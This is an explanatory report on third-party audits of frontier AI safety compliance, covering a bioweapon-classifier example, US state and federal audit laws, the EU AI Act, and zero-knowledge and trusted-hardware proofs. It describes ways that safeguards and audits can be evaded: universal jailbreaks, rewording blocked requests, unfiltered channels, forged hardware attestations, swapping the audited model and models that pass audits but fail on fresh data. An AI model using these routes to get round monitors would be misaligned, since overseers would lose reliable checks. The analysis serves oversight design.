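# Third-party audits and the quality of AI safety compliance: what auditors can and cannot verify

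## The quality problem and why audits are proposed as the answer

In a third-party AI safety audit, a body independent of an AI developer examines the developer's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria. The most important developers here are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build the most capable general-purpose models, known as "frontier" models. Several of these companies have published safety frameworks, which set out how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models, and legislators have begun to turn such promises into legal duties. A developer may have to test a model for dangerous abilities, install safeguards against misuse and assess the risks that remain.

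An outsider with some access can usually find out whether a developer carried out the required safety measures. Tests produce results, safeguards have code and logs, and a risk assessment is a document that the outsider can ask to see. The quality problem is that it is much harder to find out whether the developer carried out these measures well enough to reduce the risk. A company can run a test that is too easy, or install a filter that a patient user can get around, and still formally comply.

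### One claim, four questions

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguard blocks at least 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. Real claims come close to this. CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* reports that OpenAI's monitor for o3 and o4-mini, two of its 2025 models, blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in simulated tests. Such safeguards often rely on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor the main model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes classifiers that detect a restricted biology request or a harmful output and pass the user's request to a less capable model.

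Anyone deciding whether to rely on the 99% has four things to ask:

1. Did the developer run the test?
2. Did it test the model that people use, and does the safeguard cover all the traffic that matters?
3. Does the test measure the danger?
4. Is 99% good enough?

The developer's records should show whether it ran the test. They should include the set of prompts, a dated log of what the safeguard did with each one, and an identifier for the model version. A checker can recount the blocked prompts or, with enough access, run them again. A zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement about secret data without revealing anything else about the data, might confirm the count without exposing the prompts. If the developer tried 1,000 prompts and blocked 990, the score is 99%, but at the usual 95% confidence the true rate for prompts of that kind could lie anywhere from about 98.2% to 99.5%. To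 support a claim of "at least 99%", the developer would need about 300 prompts with no misses. Both calculations assume that the prompts are a random sample of the requests that matter, but nobody can randomly sample attacks that have not happened yet.

Records can establish coverage only in part. Version numbers and dates will show whether the developer tested the model it released. But "all the traffic" may include an app, a programming interface, other companies' products, and the developer's own staff and contractors. An auditor can go down a list of these channels and confirm that the safeguard runs on each. It is harder to confirm that the list is complete, since the developer usually wrote it. OpenAI, for instance, states in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it has monitors on all product surfaces with frontier models. To verify that claim, an auditor would need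 a complete list of those surfaces.

Anthropic first deployed models with blocking classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on its contractors' chats, which numbered 133 million, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, The Next Web's account of the company's own risk report. A test on customers' traffic could have returned 99% throughout those eleven months and missed the gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a long proposal for how the field should work, uses the term "completeness problem" for the difficulty of confirming that a developer has left out nothing material. It treats this as the core difficulty at high levels of assurance, meaning the degree of confidence that an auditor's conclusion should give its readers. It defines four levels and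 judges that the top two are not yet feasible.

Whether the test measures the danger is a question of construct validity, the match between a test and what it is meant to measure, and answering it takes judgement. The test prompts may be less devious than a real attacker's, or the test may have become too easy. OpenAI wrote in *ChatGPT agent*, its 2025 safety report on that product, that recent models scored almost perfectly on its standard test for forbidden content, and that the test no longer gave a useful signal of incremental changes in safety.

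The 99% is also measured per request, but Anthropic expects that the attackers it worries about would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. OpenAI conceded, as CADE reported, that its 98.7% did not account for users who reword a blocked request and try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 26% after 30 attempts and passes 50% after 69. But one answer is not enough to build a weapon, and an attacker who needed 30 answers would need about 3,000 attempts on average. A developer that watches for repeated blocks should have noticed long before then.

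That reassuring calculation holds only if the attempts are independent. Anthropic's greatest concern is the "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets detailed answers to most questions in a domain despite the safeguards. An attacker needs to find one only once. A rate of 99% on single requests is possible whether or not the attempts are independent, and to tell the two cases apart a checker needs to know how attackers work and which pieces of biology would help them. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, describe a similar shift in their own group's tests, from whether a model knows biology towards whether it meaningfully expands someone's ability to do harm.

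Whether 99% is good enough depends on facts outside the test, such as how many dangerous requests arrive, what a single leaked answer could lead to, and what other barriers exist. It also depends on how much the safeguard hinders legitimate users. A filter that refused every question about biology would block all the dangerous ones but be useless to students and researchers, which is why SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* presents a test that scores models on both refusing dangerous requests and permitting benign ones. Anthropic chose to let its classifiers block some requests it would rather have answered, because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Another company might reasonably choose a different balance. An auditor cannot determine from logs which choice is right, but can check that a developer gave reasons, that the evidence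 supports them, and that the developer kept to its own threshold. Someone still has to set that threshold, and if it is too low, even a faultless audit against it will confirm very little.

### Who can check

The developer has the best access and the most to lose from a bad result. Checks inside the company can be quite formal. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, for example, reviewed the test results for o3 and o4-mini and determined that neither reached the company's "High" threshold in any of the three risk categories it tracks.

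At the other extreme, a customer such as a hospital or bank can send prompts to a model and ask for documents, but it sees only the model's answers. Few customers employ anyone who could judge a test about pathogens, and a customer that sent hundreds of requests about biological weapons might lose its account.

An independent third party can bring the expertise, but getting enough access is difficult. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators get only "black-box" access, meaning they can query the model and read its outputs, much as a customer can. Evaluators who see more do so under private contracts, and the developer has a large say over timing, scope and publication.

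Governments can compel companies to give them access where the law allows, but so far they have mostly relied on agreements. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. A US executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire and keep enough specialists to do most of the work, and they would rather not concentrate oversight in one institution. Government checks can also be opaque to outsiders. In September 2026, advocacy groups used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask the White House to publish its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier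 systems.

### Evaluation, audit, certification and inspection

People use these four words loosely. Bogen (2025) argues in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* that vague terminology lets "checkbox compliance" look rigorous while ignoring real risks.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as the test that produced the 99%. Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any measurement of a model or of the organisation behind it.

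An audit is broader than an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to provide assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. An auditor may use the developer's evaluation, repeat it or commission a better one, and may also interview staff and read the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. An audit's conclusion holds only within its scope, which is the set of models, uses, sites, periods and risks it covers.

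A certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a published standard, usually for a limited time. It is often based on an audit, but the public may see only the certificate. An inspection is a direct examination of a place or object on a particular day, often by an official with a legal right to enter, such as a food inspector visiting a restaurant kitchen.

In the running example, the evaluation produces the 99% figure, and the auditor judges how far to trust it. A certificate would show customers that the safeguard had met a standard, though they may never have read that standard. An inspector could visit the developer's office and ask to see the classifier running on live traffic.

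### The case for audits, and the main doubt

The strongest argument for audits starts from developers' legitimate need to keep some evidence confidential. If the developer published its test prompts and the workings of its classifier, outsiders could judge the 99% figure, but attackers could use the same information to evade the classifier. Publication would also not be enough, because very few readers could tell whether a thousand prompts resemble what a capable attacker would ask. Without an auditor, only the developer has both the evidence and the skill to assess it, and the developer wants to release its product. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early, and they cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about companies that certify themselves. An AI safety auditor would work like a financial auditor, who reads company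 records that investors may not see and publishes a conclusion they can rely on.

Without a credible check, buyers cannot distinguish a careful developer from a careless one that makes the same safety claim at a fraction of the cost. An audit gives the careful developer a way to back up its claim. An auditor who works with several companies can also compare their practices and spread the good ones among them.

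All of this assumes that the audit is good. The main doubt about audits is that they may only move the quality problem from the developer's work to the auditor's. A reader who could not tell whether the developer had tested well must now judge whether the auditor examined well, again with little evidence beyond a document stating that someone did the work. The same four questions apply to the auditor, who may have examined only the systems the developer listed, used methods that could not have found the fault, or set too low a standard. If customers then trust the safeguard more than before, a weak audit could leave them worse off than no audit.

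Practitioners share the concern. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment to an independent assessment with vastly different levels of rigor. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and so benefits from strict entry rules, but others without that interest have reached a similar view. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none, because auditors mainly need access to people. Chiodo also thinks that an audit team must match the development team role for role, which is hard when qualified people are scarce. In *Compliance monitoring as an impactful mechanism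 of AI safety*, a practitioner says the quality of AI compliance work varies greatly and contrasts the field with the nuclear industry, which attracts specialists and can afford them.

Moving the problem might still be progress, because there will be far fewer auditors than claims to audit, and the same auditors will return each year and build a record. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* proposes comparing each auditor's performance with that of rival auditors and government institutes, and with confirmed faults that outsiders report for a reward. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a firm's accreditation, the formal recognition that the firm is competent and impartial. These remedies work only if someone can measure audit quality, the chance that an auditor discovers a serious fault and reports it.

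The matter has become urgent because six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed under a White House accord to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

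## What current laws and pledges ask auditors to check

President Trump and the leaders of the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new official name for AI) on 29 September 2026. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's four layers of controls. A company must monitor its models for dangers in areas such as biosecurity and hacking, and an internal team must check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator, whom the companies will hire this December, must then answer a narrow question: "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An independent committee of the company's board receives everyone's reports.

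"As intended" presumably means as the company intended, since the four layers contain no other standard. Suppose a developer intends its biology safeguard to block 90% of dangerous requests, and the safeguard blocks 92%. An auditor could confirm that it is operating as intended without asking whether 90% is enough.

### Adherence and adequacy

An audit of adherence checks whether a developer did what it committed to do in its safety framework or elsewhere. An audit of adequacy judges whether the framework is good enough, or whether the model is safe. Checking adherence mostly involves examining records and coverage, while judging adequacy also requires deciding whether the tests measure the danger and whether the results are good enough.

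Because an adherence audit checks a developer against its own promises, it can fail a developer with stronger safeguards and pass one with weaker safeguards. A developer that promised to block 99.9% of dangerous requests and blocked 99.5% would fail, while one that promised 90% and blocked 92% would pass, even though it let through sixteen times as large a share. A company that expects only adherence audits therefore has a reason to promise less.

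Adherence audits can still be useful when the promise is public. Outsiders can read a published framework and object that its threshold is too low, but finding out whether the company followed the framework takes inside access. This division of labour fails when the framework is vague, or when judging the threshold takes evidence that only the company holds.

### The accord and its deadlines

Under the accord, auditors check adherence, but most of the terms of the audit are still unsettled. As Desai points out, the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm that helped design a company's controls could later assess them. None of the four layers explicitly gives the auditor a right of access or requires anyone to publish the findings.

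The signatories may fill some of these gaps themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and that the accord allows for later laws but creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

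According to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to hire its auditor, form its internal monitoring team and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, Stan reports, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors may therefore arrive a month before the standards they need are in place. This sequence could work well if companies use the auditors' advice in writing the standards, but the auditors would then be judging controls they had helped to shape.

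### Illinois: a legal duty to audit adherence

Illinois was the first American state to require third-party audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind and says it goes a significant step further than California's and New York's by requiring an independent audit every year. The three laws otherwise share a template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

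The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, these companies must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including mitigations, the security of unreleased models, the risks of using models internally, and thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which the company chooses itself.

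From the same date, each company must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with this section of the Act. The auditor's report must state whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements to the company's processes for ensuring compliance. The auditor does not have to judge whether the company's thresholds are strict enough, and a company that set a weak threshold and kept to it would have complied.

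Two provisions could lead an ambitious auditor to look more closely at the substance of a company's compliance, though a cautious one might only tick them off. The section they must audit also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company announces that its safeguard blocks 99% of dangerous requests, but the test was far too easy, an auditor has grounds to ask whether the announcement is misleading. The Act exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so the auditor would have to judge whether the company's statement was reasonable. The auditor's report must also contain a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority.

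Under the Illinois Act, an auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and Illinois neither licenses auditors nor keeps a register of them. The Act refers auditors to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few of these exist so far for AI safety.

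The Act entitles the auditor to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. It does not expressly mention staff interviews or hands-on use of the models, which could matter if Chiodo is right that auditors mainly need access to people. For security, the company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits are understandable for files on biological weapons, but they would leave a later reviewer with little evidence for checking the auditor's work.

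Illinois has better publication rules. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a copy of the report, with redactions for trade secrets, security and public safety. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. The report must describe the audit's methods and the information reviewed, so outside experts will be able to judge the audit's quality to some extent. But the company makes the redactions, and it is required to send only the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Like the accord, the Act sets a date for hiring an auditor but not for finishing the audit.

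### California and Virginia: rules for auditors before a duty to audit

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires no independent audit. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies have powers to verify the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy and says California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups SB 53 with New York's law and parts of the EU's AI Act as regimes that rely mainly on companies' own assessments and disclosures.

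In 2026 California enacted two measures on AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, a common American term for AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and prohibits anyone who is not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. The Transparency Coalition is an advocacy group whose staff testified at the California hearings, so it has an interest in presenting the measures as a success.

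Neither measure requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor, so neither yet settles whether auditors would check adherence (whether a company follows its own framework) or adequacy (whether its safeguards are strong enough). The SB 813 standards could lead California to either. If the working groups write procedures for comparing a company's conduct with its framework, registered auditors will learn to check adherence. A standard for how strong a biology safeguard must be would require them to assess adequacy, and the working groups would have to agree on a numerical threshold.

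Virginia, at an earlier stage, has enacted HB 797, which directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes to plan. Until then, Virginia has no criterion for auditors to check against, no rule on their access and no audits.

### A federal proposal to judge adequacy

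The clearest attempt to make auditors judge whether safety measures are adequate is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June 2026 from a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives. It would require large frontier developers to retain a federally licensed auditor within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The auditor would check compliance, much as in Illinois, but would also assess whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

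Under the draft's definition, mitigation is acceptable if it is adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. A company could not satisfy this criterion by promising little, but the criterion is very hard to apply. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss is $100 million a year, which the benefits of a popular model would easily outweigh. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion a year, and the benefits may not outweigh it. No existing test can reliably distinguish those two probabilities, so two competent auditors could examine the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. The criterion also permits more risk from a more useful model, even if the people exposed to the risk are not the ones who benefit.

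Obernolte and Trahan's proposal would leave the choice of method largely to the auditors. An applicant for a licence would submit a plan with its proposed benchmarks and methods, and the director of a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to find every element of the plan adequate. The director would then be responsible for judging the quality of audit methods, but would have some means of doing so. The director could order an extra audit to reproduce an earlier finding, and would have to revoke the licence of an auditor whose approved models turned out to lack acceptable mitigation or whose methods had become obsolete. A licensed auditor would therefore risk more by writing a lenient report than an Illinois auditor, who has no licence to lose.

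The auditor would have broader access than in Illinois, covering records, personnel and systems, and would have to disclose any material limits on that access. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the auditor would have to tell the director within seven days. The auditor would also sign an opinion on whether the company's proposed fixes were adequate. Illinois law doesn't require anyone to judge a company's response to recommendations until the next year's audit.

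The full reports would go to the Center, and the public would see only periodic summaries of aggregate findings. A hospital choosing between two developers could learn that the industry had weaknesses, but not which developer had them. Another clause would bar governments from regulating companies on the basis of certain information those companies share with the Center. It is unclear how that fits with the Center's power to refer audit findings to the Attorney General. The section that establishes the Center would expire three years after enactment, leaving perhaps two years of audits from which to judge the auditors.

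A separate bipartisan bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported on 15 September 2026 that OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the audits, and had not previously endorsed a federal mandate of this kind. This description of the bill gives no criterion for passing or failing a model, so the audits may not test adequacy, even though auditing "models" sounds closer to that than auditing compliance does.

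### The European Union: two separate systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires conformity assessment, which is close to a traditional product inspection, for "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. The assessment checks whether a system meets legal requirements on matters such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight. Because the legislature wrote these requirements, and they include keeping residual risk acceptable, the assessment leans towards checking adequacy. But for most of the listed uses, the provider assesses itself. An outside "notified body", which a national authority has designated as competent, is involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products such as medical devices that already needed one. It examines the technical documentation and may, under certain conditions, get access to training data and the model. Its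 report is not public, although a public database records the certificate for many systems.

Most of these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products.

A different part of the Act covers frontier models. Its duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with the Commission's enforcement powers starting a year later. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and mitigate systemic risks, but it does not require an outside audit. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. Its signatories commit to having qualified independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already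 shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator after a genuine search. The evaluators should get adequate access, including, where appropriate, to versions of the model with few safeguards.

These evaluators produce evidence about the model itself, which is relevant to whether the developer's framework is adequate, but the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the Code, each signatory must itself assess, at least once a year, two separate questions: whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed it. The EU's AI Office receives the reports and can challenge them, and the public gets summaries where these are needed to deal with the risk.

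### The texts compared

| Text and status | What is checked, against what | Who may audit | Access | Published | Side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord; voluntary, auditor due by 31 December 2026 | Controls, against the company's intentions | "Independent" auditor or evaluator, undefined | No stated right | No stated duty | Adherence |
| Illinois SB 315; law, audits from 2028 | Compliance with the Act and the company's own framework | Competent third party with no financial interest | Necessary materials, with security limits | Summary and redacted report | Mainly adherence |
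| California SB 53; law | Companies' claims about risks and practices | Government bodies; no audit duty | Set by state powers | Companies' own disclosures | No audit |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405; reported enacted | Standards still to come | Registered auditors | Still to come | Register of auditors | Undecided |
| Virginia HB 797; reported enacted | Study of licensing only | Still to come | Still to come | Still to come | Undecided |
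| Great American AI Act; discussion draft | Compliance, and whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Federally licensed auditors | Records, staff and systems | Aggregate findings | Both |
| FRONTIER Act; bill | Models; criterion unclear | Third party | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| EU conformity assessment; law, phased in | High-risk systems, against legal requirements | Usually the provider, sometimes a notified body | Documents; data and model under conditions | Database entry for many systems | Leans to adequacy |
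| EU Code of Practice; voluntary | Models, for systemic risks | Qualified external evaluators | Adequate access to the model | Summaries where needed | Evidence on adequacy |

No American law requires an independent auditor to judge whether a frontier model is safe enough. Lobbying is one explanation, since companies have reason to prefer a standard they write themselves. But legislators who wanted such an audit would also struggle to specify one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and that there is little agreement on the key risks. If legislators demanded a verdict on safety now, auditors might confidently give one without a sound way to reach it. If legislators require auditors to check only whether companies follow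 their own standards, the findings will be better founded but will address an easier question, and many readers will not notice the difference.

Federal law may replace state audit requirements. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law instead of its own if the federal law requires audits that are at least as strict. An adequacy audit like the one in Obernolte and Trahan's draft might well qualify. The draft also has a section on the "federalization" of state laws on AI model development, which could override the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit takes place.

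## What a machine-checked proof of compliance establishes

Illinois will let developers restrict auditors to reading sensitive files on company premises and limit what they copy. Cryptography offers another way to protect secrets during an audit. A developer can prove a fact about a model without showing the model to anyone, and the auditor runs a program that accepts or rejects the proof.

### Proving a fact about a secret model

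Suppose the developer in the running example wants to prove that its biology safeguard blocked at least 99% of a set of dangerous requests. The safeguard is a classifier, and the developer keeps its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, secret. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, describe the usual procedure, with an insurer's claims model as their example. For the safeguard it would go like this:

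1. The developer commits to the classifier. It feeds the weights and a random number into a scrambling function and publishes the short string that comes out, known as a commitment.
2. The developer and the auditor agree on a property with a yes-or-no answer, such as "this classifier blocks at least 990 of these 1,000 requests".
3. The developer produces a zero-knowledge proof that the classifier behind the commitment has the property.
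4. After release, the developer attaches a further proof to each verdict, showing that the same committed classifier produced it.

A commitment is a published string that stands for the classifier's weights. It must be hiding, so that nobody can learn the weights from the string, and binding, so that the developer cannot later claim that the string stands for a different classifier. Without binding, a developer could pass the audit with a strict classifier and deploy a lax one.

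The proof must be complete, meaning that an honest developer whose classifier has the property can convince the auditor. It must also be sound, meaning that a developer whose classifier lacks the property has only a negligible chance of convincing the auditor.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a short proof can cover billions of secret operations. Software rewrites the model's computation as additions and multiplications of whole numbers, with lookup tables for the steps that do not fit that form. The developer encodes all the intermediate values in a polynomial, and the auditor's program queries its value at a few random points. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so if the program picks its points from an enormous range, the check will almost certainly expose a developer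 who altered even one step.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZKAudit, an early version for neural networks, built for image classifiers and simple recommender systems. The developer commits to its training data as well as its weights, and proves that training on those data produced those weights. Users can then ask any question they can write as a program, such as whether the data include a copyrighted work, and receive the answer with a proof. An audit cost as little as $10 for a recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture, and it does not protect against manipulated training data, because a developer that trains on misleading data can still correctly prove that it did the training as described.

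### The cost at today's model sizes

Proofs about large language models were slow to generate until recently. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, a 2024 system, at 388 seconds to prove a single run of a model with 7 billion parameters.

By November 2026 the figures were much better. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that proving a 32-billion-parameter model's computation on a request of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU). Generating the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation and costs 6.4 cents, so proofs for 10,000 such requests would cost about $640. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. Solberg therefore recommends the current version only for models whose weights are already public.

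Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, it can prove results from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion parameters, at 111 tokens a second on one high-end GPU. By default, each proof covers a text of 1,024 tokens and confirms only the next token. That could suit a classifier whose verdict is a single word, and at that rate 10,000 verdicts would take about 26 hours. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that FlashProve's proving time is 71 to 93 times what a server normally needs to read a prompt. A developer could feasibly do this for an audit of a few thousand requests, but hardly for every request a popular service receives.

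FlashProve and Sable both prove facts about a whole-number version of the model. Developers normally serve models with floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding depends on the hardware and on which requests the server processes together. Solberg found that the whole-number version of one model picked the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a sample of text. The whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. An auditor who certified the whole-number classifier would therefore have certified one similar but not identical to the classifier in use. A developer could remove the discrepancy by serving the whole-number version, if it accepted some loss of quality.

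Song would not change the served model and would prove only a random sample of the computations behind each answer. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving. Song designed the system to catch providers that secretly switch to a cheaper model to save money, and lists small changes to the output among the cheats it does not cover. In a biology safeguard, a verdict may be only one token long, so a small change could reverse it.

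Proofs of training are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but each proof covers a challenge of only 512 tokens, while developers train large models on trillions.

### Signed results from trusted hardware

A developer can also keep its model secret by running the test inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory and keeps out even the machine's owner. The hardware then issues an attestation, a signed statement of which program ran, on which inputs, and with what result.

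*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a three-step procedure. First, the developer may compress its model inside the sealed environment, which signs a record linking the compressed version to the original. Next, the auditor loads encrypted test code and questions, the developer loads the encrypted model, and the environment runs the test and publishes the signed score in a public log. Finally, when a customer sends a prompt, the environment checks that the running model matches the one in the log and signs the answer.

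The prototype that Schnabl and colleagues built ran an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. Similar processors without the sealed environment cost $2.61, and an ordinary GPU cost $0.12. Doing without a GPU therefore multiplied the cost by about 22, and the sealed environment multiplied it by a further 2.2. They expect an overhead as small as 5 times on GPUs that support sealed environments. The prototype also needed a compressed model, so any signed score would apply only to that version, which scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU.

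| System | Largest model in its main tests | Extra cost | Hides the weights? | What a reader must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve (zero-knowledge proof) | 400 billion parameters | 71–93 times normal reading of a prompt | Yes | The cryptography and its software; that the whole-number version is close enough |
| Sable (proof without zero knowledge) | 32 billion | 41–50 times | No | The same |
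| Attestable Audits (trusted hardware) | 8 billion, compressed | About 48 times an ordinary GPU; perhaps 5 times with suitable GPUs | Yes | The hardware's maker, and whoever has physical access to the machine |

Physical access is a serious weakness. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026), a later design with a similar name, cites TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers extracted the signing keys of current hardware with equipment costing under $1,000. Anyone with such a key can forge attestations. Imamura therefore wants a neutral party, such as a cloud company, to host the machine. This may be hard to arrange for frontier AI, because the largest cloud companies develop frontier models or have invested in companies that do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper on how rival states could check each other, adds that chip suppliers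 may be untrustworthy.

Developers have their own reasons to improve this hardware. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes work with Pattern Labs on servers that must prove they are trustworthy before they can read encrypted data, partly to prevent theft of model weights. An auditor might later be able to use equipment that a company installed for its own security.

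Scaramuzza and colleagues observe that zero-knowledge auditing shifts trust rather than eliminating it. They also warn of a "deployment integrity gap", in which a developer could keep committing to the audited model while running a different one for customers. They suggest combining a zero-knowledge proof, to establish what the committed model can do, with hardware attestation, to establish that it is the model in use.

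### What the developer has proved

With either technique, an auditor could confirm that this classifier blocked at least 990 of these 1,000 requests without seeing the classifier itself. This would show whether the developer ran the test and got the score it reported. The auditor would still have to trust that the test is realistic, the threshold is high enough, the coverage is complete and the requests are labelled correctly.

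Proofs attached to individual verdicts help reveal gaps in coverage only if somebody checks whether any are missing. A customer whose insurance claim was denied has good reason to check that the certified model made the decision, but an attacker who finds a channel without a classifier has no reason to report the missing proof. The contractor chats that Anthropic left outside its biology classifiers would have produced no verdicts and so no proofs. An auditor who examined only proofs would have found nothing wrong, and would have needed a complete log of the traffic from another source to notice the gap.

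Imamura acknowledges a similar limit in the design, which does not assess the quality of the audit tools. Whoever relies on the result must decide how much to trust it. The tool might be a simple scanner for programming errors or an AI model that evaluates documents. In either case, the attestation would confirm that the tool produced a verdict, whether or not the verdict was sensible.

Imamura also points out that a developer can run many audits and show only the favourable ones. If an inadequate model had a 5% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it would pass at least one 64% of the time. Imamura proposes that the people who rely on audits specify in advance which tests they require.

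### A certified model that fails on new data

Even the narrow claim about the test score can mislead. Luck and colleagues built models that a cryptographic audit would certify as more than 99% accurate on the audit data, but that scored below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. An insurer could use such a model to pass the audit and then wrongly deny most claims. They got similar results with a measure of fairness, where a model could treat men and women alike in the audit data but very differently elsewhere.

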